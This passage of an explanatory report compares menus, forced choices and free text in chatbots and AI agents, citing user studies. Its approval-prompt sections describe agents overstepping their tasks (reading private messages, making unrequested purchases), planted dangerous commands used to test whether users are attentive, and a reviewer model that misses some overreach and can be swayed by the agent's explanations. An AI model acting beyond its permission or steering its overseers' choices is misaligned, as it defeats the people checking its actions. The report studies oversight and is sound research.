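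| Model | Correct in ordinary text | Correct in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5's result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that JSON slightly improved the same model's mathematics. The difference is probably due to length, since Fan's form had many fields and Haiku lost most of its accuracy because it reached its output limit. But GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan raised the limit, and even Opus 4.7, a stronger model, solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems in JSON. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so large losses are far from universal.

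A medicine helper should let the model reason before it fills in a short form. In one of Fan's tests on competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, the mechanism many assistants use to take actions. The accuracy fell because the model went straight to the answer. The loss would probably be far smaller for sorting a message into one of five topics, which is much easier. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models, which a company might choose to save money, can struggle with both the problem and the format, and give a correctly formatted wrong answer. No format will fix a misunderstanding either, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* points out.

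### Forced choices in tests of AI models

Fixed formats can also mislead people who evaluate a model. Researchers often measure a model's political views with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given language models this test, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

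When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the four options without insisting on a choice, even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that made no choice, the models said they could not express an opinion in 95, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only six. A forced choice would have turned many of these balanced answers into political positions.

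They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each statement, for example in a blog post, and take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This looks rather like acquiescence in people, but it could also reflect a tendency to disagree in essays.

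Open answers weren't stable either. Small changes to the prompt's wording produced contradictory positions on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and ten for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice test. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Researchers still use the test because it makes large comparisons easy. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that forced answers miss much of what a model would express in open conversation, but defends the test by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on a range of questionnaires. That is some evidence that the test gets the overall direction right, and both models in Röttger and colleagues' paraphrasing test stayed on the libertarian left. But if the other questionnaires also force a choice, their agreement doesn't show what a model will write when someone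 asks for help with an essay.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people will actually use them. This applies to safety tests too, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the answer format changed how often models seemed to underestimate emergencies. A test with fixed answers is appropriate if the medicine helper's model only sorts messages into topics, but if the model also writes the advice, someone has to read what it writes.

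## How much usefulness is lost?

A menu can leave users worse off even if every reply behind it is correct. In a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, a user whose tablets are too big to swallow may find no button for her problem. Others reach the right button only after several screens. Buttons also make a chatbot feel less like someone to talk to, so some users may give up sooner. On the other hand, a user who wants to know about wine needs only two taps, while typing "can I have a glass of wine with these?" takes 38 characters. He can also see which topics the chatbot covers.

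Researchers have measured several of these losses and gains, mostly in customer service. Few of their experiments used a strict menu, so they provide little evidence of how much usefulness is lost when an option is missing.

### Buttons and typing in customer service

Haugeland, Følstad and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the user experience of customer service chatbots*, ran a randomised experiment with 35 people in which some conversations relied mainly on buttons and others mainly on typing. The results suggested that buttons made the chatbot more practical and more enjoyable to use. Typing didn't make it seem more human, apparently because the chatbot was too inflexible to respond well to what people wrote. The advantage of buttons was uncertain with so few people, and it may have shrunk since, because a current language model would respond better to typed messages.

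An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Design for Fast Request Fulfillment or Natural Interaction*, Diederich, Brendel and colleagues (2019) asked people to use a chatbot to check an order, change its delivery address and request an email confirmation. One version of the chatbot accepted only typing, while the other also offered buttons. The researchers expected the buttons to increase satisfaction.

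| Average rating | Typing only (33 people) | Buttons offered (44 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the chatbot seemed (9-point scale) | 7.47 | 6.65 | .022 |
| Sense of human contact (7-point scale) | 3.52 | 3.05 | .049 |
| Satisfaction (7-point scale) | 4.53 | 4.21 | .087 |

The difference in satisfaction could be due to chance. Judging by the reported figures, buttons could plausibly lower satisfaction by as much as 0.7 points or raise it by as much as 0.05, so a large gain is unlikely. The result for human contact is borderline (p = .049), so it may depend on the researchers' decision to exclude three people, all from the typing group, for careless answers.

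The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Diederich and colleagues chose tasks so specific that the chatbot could process most of what people typed, which left little for buttons to improve. Their chatbot also had a name, Linda, a cartoon portrait and pauses that simulated typing. Buttons spoil the impression of talking to a person, which the medicine helper doesn't give anyway. The loss would matter more on a service such as Character.AI, where the feeling of a conversation was much of the appeal.

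Neither experiment shows what happens when the list lacks the option a user needs. In the 2019 study, one of the buttons always matched the task, and people could type instead. They pressed a button in 78% of the cases where they could, so most people seem to find buttons convenient when the right one is there.

Buttons may help most when people don't know what a chatbot can do. Diederich and colleagues cite a 2012 case study of chatbots that had disappeared from French commercial websites. It found that companies often failed to make the chatbots' limits clear and that users became frustrated when their questions went unanswered. Chaves and Gerosa recommend that chatbots advertise their functions and suggest a next step, both of which a chatbot can do while keeping its text box.

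### Telephone menus and open questions

The largest comparison comes from a call centre. Suhm and colleagues (2002) collected data on 95,904 callers who heard an ordinary touch-tone menu and 3,759 who were randomly diverted to a system that asked for a brief reason for the call. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* reports that 88.5% of the callers who were asked for a reason gave one, while 75.1% of those who heard the menu chose an option from it. The other 24.9% pressed 0 straight away to escape the menu. Some of them may have had a reason that wasn't on the menu, but others probably wanted to speak to a person whatever the options were.

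The open question also saved time. Callers reached a destination in an average of 16.5 seconds, compared with 35.9 seconds by keypad, even though the speech system had to repeat its question more often. The speech system put 78% of calls in the right category. A well-designed touch-tone menu typically routes 70–75% correctly, though that figure doesn't come from this call centre. Each misdirected caller lost about 164 seconds, so an improvement of three to eight percentage points would save another 5 to 13 seconds per call on average.

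The open question did better than the menu even though speech recognition in 2002 was poor by today's standards. But the study changed several things at once, since callers spoke instead of pressing keys and a single question replaced several layers of menu. Suhm also worked for BBN Technologies, which sold this kind of system.

In Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, Suhm describes customers who want to cancel their telephone service because they can no longer afford it. A menu may have no option for this, so some choose "moving" and others choose "other". An open question lets them explain, although many callers give answers as vague as "I have a question about my bill".

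Suhm also describes a system that sorted calls into more than 40 categories. It was right at least half the time for almost all of the ten most common reasons for calling, but could be very inaccurate for rare ones. A telephone company can send people who call for rare reasons to a general agent at little cost. In the medicine helper, people with rare reasons would include those who had taken an overdose.

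Open questions do worse than a list of options when callers don't know what to expect. *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Witt and Williams, 2003) reports on live calls diverted from two hotlines. On a technical support line for a consumer electronics company, some callers heard four options and said which one they wanted. Others heard "What can I help you with?", then a pause, then the options. Depending on the greeting, 47–67% of the first group gave an answer that was clear enough to route the call, compared with 31–46% of the second. Between 18% and 36% of the second group were obviously confused, and might say only "Hello?". On a line for a company's own employees, who knew roughly what it was for, 71% of answers to the list were usable, compared with 67–73% of answers to the open questions.

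This finding may be less dated than most because people judged whether the answers were usable, so it doesn't depend on the speech recognition of 2003. A modern assistant could ask a confused caller a follow-up question, but it would still have to deal with the confusion. Results from the employees' line are another reason to put the open question first. Witt and Williams found that a more specific prompt after a failed open question raised the share of usable answers, while repeating a list that had already failed lowered it.

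Older people can find touch-tone menus particularly hard. Human Factors International describes a study by Delude (2002) in which 22 students and 22 older people tried one task on each of six telephone systems. At least five tasks were completed by 82% of the students but only 32% of the older people, and half of the older people completed only one or two. They struggled with the speed of the recording and with jargon, and often could not recover from a mistake. An on-screen menu lets people read at their own pace, but jargon is no easier to understand on a screen. The one voice-operated system had the highest success rate, but one system is not enough to show that voice control was the reason.

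People don't always prefer the method that works best for them. In *Choosing speech or touchtone modality for navigation within a telephony natural language*, Lai and Lee had 16 people retrieve messages by speech and by keypad. Most preferred speech, although they were faster and more successful with the keypad. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor substitute for counting how many people got what they needed.

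Language models have probably made open questions more useful. *Beyond IVR Touch-Tones* (Rojas-Galeano, 2025) tested how well GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, could match requests to 23 destinations in a fictional telephone company's menu. The model matched 89% of 230 requests correctly, and 87% of a larger set that added rougher paraphrases. Its accuracy on the larger set fell to 77% when it was given a long description of the menu instead of a short list of destinations.

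These figures aren't comparable with Suhm's 78%, because another language model wrote the requests and made each one fit a single destination, so no request fell outside the menu. The tested model also had to reply with only a keypad code, which can make a small model less accurate. Even with the short list, it identified only a fifth of the "mobile device support" requests in the larger set. Rojas-Galeano suggests that failures like this may reveal overlapping options, which would confuse human callers too.

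### Reporting a crime by form or chatbot

In a Canadian study, an online form and a chatbot received similar ratings but collected different amounts of information. In *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting*, Carr, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to report two invented scams, one through each system. The form began with multiple-choice questions and ended with a text box. The chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, asked people to describe what had happened, then asked for missing details one at a time.

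On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot 6.46 for ease of use and the form 5.88. For satisfaction, they rated the chatbot 6.17 and the form 5.96. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports higher satisfaction with the chatbot. When asked to choose, 58% preferred the chatbot and 38% the form.

The chatbot's reports were more complete, averaging 84% compared with 75% for the form (p = .028). Some of the form's questions confused people. One participant, reporting goods that never arrived, didn't know how to answer "Has any merchandise been sold and or sent?" and picked an option that didn't match the scenario. Another wondered whether gift cards counted as merchandise. But someone else said the form's categories were a useful reminder, much as checklists were for patients in the drug trials.

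Much of the chatbot's advantage may come from its follow-up questions, but a form could also ask some of these, such as the order number. Some participants found the chatbot slow, and one felt pressure to reply quickly. Another hesitated to give it a gift card number because the scam had involved giving that number to a stranger.

The study compared two interfaces and did not measure safety. Its participants were mostly confident computer users reporting something that had never happened to them. Real victims might value the guidance more, or might lack the patience for it. On Symptomate, where people had symptoms of their own, users were more likely to finish the questionnaire than the chat, so being able to type doesn't always keep people engaged.

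### Scripted and generative therapy

Most trials of therapy chatbots test whether people improve more with a chatbot than without one. Trials that compare chatbot designs usually vary how the program produces its replies, so both kinds of trial provide only indirect evidence about limiting users to fixed options.

Scripted programs can do some good. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes the first trial of Woebot, in which college students used it for two weeks while a control group only received information. Depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

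Reviews that pool many trials have reached similar conclusions. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 35 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* summarises the review's finding that chatbots reduced depression and distress but made no significant difference to overall well-being. It also cites an analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 participants, in which the benefits did not consistently last.

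Newer reviews compare types of chatbot. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health* (2025) pooled 17 comparisons in adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations on average. The most reliable benefit came from retrieval-based chatbots, which pick their replies from a stored collection. Rule-based chatbots had a smaller but significant effect. Generative chatbots may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (2025) likewise found a modest effect on depression for rule-based chatbots and too little evidence to judge language models.

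These averages are a poor basis for ranking the designs because the trials differed in who took part, how ill they were and what the control group received. The second review found that rule-based chatbots did particularly well against control groups that received nothing, which are easy to outperform. Writers also sort the programs differently. *The Digital Mirror* lists Woebot among the first generative therapy systems, although Woebot relied mainly on scripts.

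A fairer test gives similar people two versions of the same program. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial from 2023 that randomly assigned 79 people to a rule-based Woebot and 81 to one with generative features. Neither the participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which version. This design isolates the effect of the generative features, but a trial this small has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.44 standard deviations or more. That is as large as Woebot's whole advantage over an information sheet in the first trial, so this trial could have missed a worthwhile difference between the two versions.

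Later research has moved away from scripts. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. The trial can help people choose between a specialised chatbot and a general one, but it had no scripted group.

Woebot's maker closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements. She also said that the agency had not yet worked out how to handle large language models. If she is right, the closure is poor evidence that people had tired of scripted conversations. It does suggest that getting a script approved may be expensive even when designers can check it in advance.

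### How many completed tasks is one harm worth?

Designers choosing between a menu and free text need to weigh lost usefulness against harm. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who use the medicine helper with a strict menu, 760 complete their task and one comes to harm. With free text, 850 complete their task and five come to harm. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison works with any others.

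Let *w* be the number of completed tasks that would make up for one harm. The menu scores 760 − *w* and free text scores 850 − 5*w*. The menu is better if

760 − *w* > 850 − 5*w*, so 4*w* > 90 and *w* > 22.5

With the menu, users complete 90 fewer tasks and four harms are prevented, so the menu is better only if one harm outweighs 22.5 completed tasks. A hospital admission surely does, but an upset stomach that passes by evening may not, particularly if some of the 90 people had urgent questions.

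An escape option changes both figures. Suppose the designers add a text box marked "something else". Of the 240 people the strict menu fails, 100 use the box and 70 of them get what they came for. Ten people who would have succeeded with the buttons type a question instead and fail. One more person is harmed because the program misinterprets a message.

| Design | Tasks completed per 1,000 users | Harms per 1,000 users | Best choice if one harm outweighs |
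|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 850 | 5 | fewer than 10 tasks |
| Menu with a text box | 820 | 2 | 10 to 60 tasks |
| Strict menu | 760 | 1 | more than 60 tasks |

Adding a text box to the strict menu results in 60 more completed tasks and one more harm. Compared with free text, the menu with a text box loses 30 tasks and prevents three harms. It is therefore the best of the three designs if preventing one harm is worth between 10 and 60 completed tasks. If a pharmacist read the messages and caught both people who would otherwise be harmed, this design would beat the strict menu on both tasks and harms, although someone would have to pay the pharmacist.

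The calculation so far leaves out harm to people who leave without an answer. There are 240 such people with the strict menu and 150 with free text. If one in 30 of them comes to harm, that adds eight harms to the menu and five to free text, for totals of nine and ten. The menu then prevents only one harm for its 90 lost tasks, so it is the better choice only if preventing that harm matters more than completing 90 tasks. If the risk to people who leave is greater than one in 22.5, the menu causes more harm than free text and also completes fewer tasks. The program's records would not show these added harms, because they happen after people leave.

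Real figures would be hard to collect. A trial would need roughly 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one and five harms per 1,000 people. Of the randomised comparisons above, only the call-centre study was that large, and it measured how well the system routed calls.

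## How do today's assistants use option lists and approval buttons?

Most general-purpose assistants in late 2026 let people type whatever they like and show options only at particular moments. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands on someone's computer, might stop to ask which database to use and suggest three. It might also stop before deleting a folder and offer only "approve" and "deny". These limits are much looser than a strict menu, and in many cases the model writes the options itself during the conversation.

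### Multiple-choice questions from the model

According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build apps on Claude Code, its coding agent, the Claude model can write up to four questions, each with two to four options, and send them to the app when there are several reasonable ways to do a task. The developer decides how they look on screen but can't add questions to the set.

If the user ignores the questions, the agent waits indefinitely, unless the developer has set it to shut down and resume later. Whether the user can type an answer depends on the app. Anthropic warns that Claude's options won't always cover what people want, and advises developers to add an "Other" choice with a text box. If a developer skips this step, users can only choose among Claude's options for that question, and no person has checked those options.

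Other products always let users give an answer that isn't listed, rather than leaving that choice to the developer. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can use through Telegram, Discord or Slack, always accepts a typed answer. Its instructions reserve option lists for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, always adds "Other" to multiple-choice questions. Users must answer each question unless the agent marks it as optional.

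*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 57% of whom wanted the agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. A good ten-second question could prevent an hour of wasted work.

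Research on search engines shows that a poor clarifying question can do harm. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people tasks such as finding out about Bellevue, a city in Washington state. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant and listed five. A poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, and offered its history, facilities, address, homepage and contact details. Poor questions made people less successful and less satisfied, although a good question afterwards helped. Results were best when people saw only good questions, which also saved time. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) found that even mediocre questions did harm, so it may be better to ask nothing than to ask one of those.

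The people searching for Bellevue could ignore the question and carry on, but a coding agent stops work until the user answers. However, current language models probably ask fewer bad questions like the one about the hospital.

People also give wrong answers to reasonable questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), an experimental system asked people about a product they were trying to find, and 12–17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. If errors were independent, four questions would produce at least one wrong answer 40–53% of the time at that rate (1 − 0.88⁴ to 1 − 0.83⁴). Developers presumably know their own projects better than these people knew the products, but an agent that treats every click as final will still act on some wrong answers.

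### Forms from outside services

The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a standard for connecting assistants to outside services, such as a travel company's booking system. A service can request information from the user partway through a job, using a form in the assistant's app or a link to a web page. The service's developers normally write the options, so they can check a list of seat types once and reuse it for every customer. The Model Context Protocol (2025) allows lists that accept one choice or several, and forms with answers already filled in. Prefilled answers save effort, but they also make the service's preferred answer the easiest to give, as "yes" is for a confirmation question. Users can type freely only where the form has a text box.

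An unfamiliar service could also use a form to steal information. The protocol forbids services from requesting passwords or payment details through forms and requires them to send the user to a web page instead. The first version to support forms, Model Context Protocol (2025), also directed apps to show the service making the request and give users clear ways to decline or cancel.

The Model Context Protocol's software for Python programmers treats declining and cancelling as separate outcomes. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, defines declining as an explicit refusal and cancelling as closing the request without choosing. This distinction makes the user's intent clearer, since someone who declines to give their date of birth has made a decision, while someone who closes the form may just be busy. A strict menu that users can't decline or close can't record either response.

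### Suggestions that people can ignore

Suggested replies are the least restrictive of these designs. After answering a question, an assistant might show buttons such as "Make it shorter" or "Give me an example" beside the text box. A model usually writes these suggestions, and the user can type something else instead.

As with survey lists, click counts don't show how many people chose a suggestion that was only close to what they meant. To find out whether suggestions change what people write, a company could hide them from a random sample of users and compare that group's messages with everyone else's.

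Search engines have offered similar buttons for years. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied a panel on Bing that asked a question above the search results and offered up to five answers. Trained annotators judged the panels for 2,000 searches and rated only 6.4% as good and 86.5% as fair, mostly because the list left out something the person might have meant. But 89.1% of the results pages behind the buttons were good, so people whose meaning was on the list were well served.

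The layout also affected which answers people chose. Zamani and colleagues compared panels that differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers. When there were two answers, moving an answer from second place to first brought it more clicks in 56% of comparisons. With four or five answers, first place had no advantage over second, but longer answers tended to attract more clicks. A designer who uses click counts to rank what people want will therefore be partly measuring the length of the answers.

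People who used the panel showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing's users overall, as measured by signs such as quickly rewording a search. This is weak evidence that the panel helped, because people chose whether to use it and many searches had no panel.

### Does a 97% approval rate mean that people aren't looking?

An approval prompt appears when an agent tries to do something it doesn't yet have permission to do, such as running a command. The model proposes the action, and the app's developer decides which buttons to show. Apps built on Claude Code can let the user approve the action, edit it first, or approve it and skip similar prompts in future. The user can also refuse and type a reason, which Claude reads before trying something else. The agent waits until the user responds. Unlike a list of approved actions, this design lets the agent propose almost anything and relies on the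 user to reject unwanted actions.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither figure by itself shows that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are sound, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%, the same rate as someone who rejects three at random.

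People who approve nearly every request may still be blocking most of the unnecessary ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 non-programmers supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to review each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. If they judged equally well when only one action in 100 was unnecessary, they would approve about 94% of all requests while still blocking about 60% of the unnecessary ones.

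Some people in that experiment may also have approved actions deliberately. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome.

Researchers can tell careful users from careless ones by planting a dangerous request and counting how many people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who were working on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

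This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. However, the testers risked little because the code wasn't theirs, so the result may exaggerate how careless developers are with their own files. Part of the fall during sessions may also have occurred because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The gap between 13.6% and Yan's 59.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unnecessary, which gave people a reason to stay alert. The prompts also described each action in everyday language, while developers often see a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports analysed in that paper.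 In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't explain enough.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they tire of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One person interviewed for the study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention, though it won't catch a dangerous command that looks routine.

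Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use, which may expose people to more reports of incidents, doesn't seem to fully explain it.

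### Fewer prompts

Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions when the assistant asked. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The groups may also have differed slightly, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group.

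Anthropic has instead replaced most prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. In October, the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. The second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89%. It missed only six that the testers had caught, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

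The earlier account reports a less favourable result, with the reviewer missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, although it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. Its evidence makes a good case that an automatic reviewer is safer than a tired person, but not that it is safer than an attentive person with a clear prompt.

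Users also have less chance to see what the agent is doing when software makes these decisions for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### When the model frames the choice

If a strict menu leaves out an important option, its designers can find and fix the gap because everyone sees the same menu. A list written by a model may appear only once, so its gaps are harder to find. Suppose the medicine helper now uses a language model, and a man types that his tablets make him feel sick. The helper asks what he would like to try and offers taking them with food, taking them at bedtime or asking about another brand. These suggestions are reasonable for someone on the right dose, but he has been taking twice as many tablets as he should.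 He presses "with food", and the log shows a clear request with no sign of the double dose.

An "Other" button may not help a user who doesn't know that his dose is the problem. Similarly, a developer may not know that the best way to speed up a slow web page is to delete an unnecessary database query, and an agent might offer only three ways to store copies of the data. As with any forced choice, the developer's click shows only which of the three they preferred.

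The Bing panels suggest that such gaps were common in 2020. Today's models probably leave out less, but users still can't easily tell when an option is missing. Developers could estimate how often this happens by having experts write down the reasonable answers to a sample of questions before seeing the model's lists.

A question can also make people less likely to notice a fault in the part of a plan it covers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write three candidate questions for each decision, and two researchers rated them and kept the best. Each option described a benefit and a drawback. Even so, people correctly described the planted fault in 23% of plans when it was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. People who were asked about installing a smart lock, for example, may have assumed that the assistant had taken care of the installation.

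Anthropic gives its automatic reviewer the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but withholds Claude's explanations because they might influence the reviewer to make a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also received Claude's messages and the results of Claude's actions. People who answer Claude's multiple-choice questions don't have this protection, because Claude writes the options.

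An agent can also read too much into an answer. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning overwriting the project's history. A click on "tidy up the project" could cause the same confusion, especially if the model wrote the label and the user never learned which files it planned to delete.

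### Compared with a strict menu

| Design | Clarity of intent | What designers can check in advance | Coverage | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict menu | Clear if the right option is there, misleading if it isn't | Every option, and every reply if the replies are stored | Only needs the designers thought of | Low, except for people whose option is missing |
| Model-written question with "Other" | Clear among the options shown, but the model chose the framing | The number of questions and options, but not their content | Wide, if users realise that something is missing | Moderate, because work stops until they answer |
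| Form from an outside service | Clear for specific details, with refusal separate from cancellation | Usually the whole form | Only what the service asks about, plus any text boxes | Low for short forms |
| Suggested replies | Uncertain, because a click may be an approximation | Very little if a model writes them | Anything the user can type | Very low, because users can ignore them |
| Approve-or-deny prompt | Clear for one action, if the user understands it | Which kinds of action trigger a prompt | Any action the agent proposes, but not alternatives it never mentions | High when prompts are frequent |
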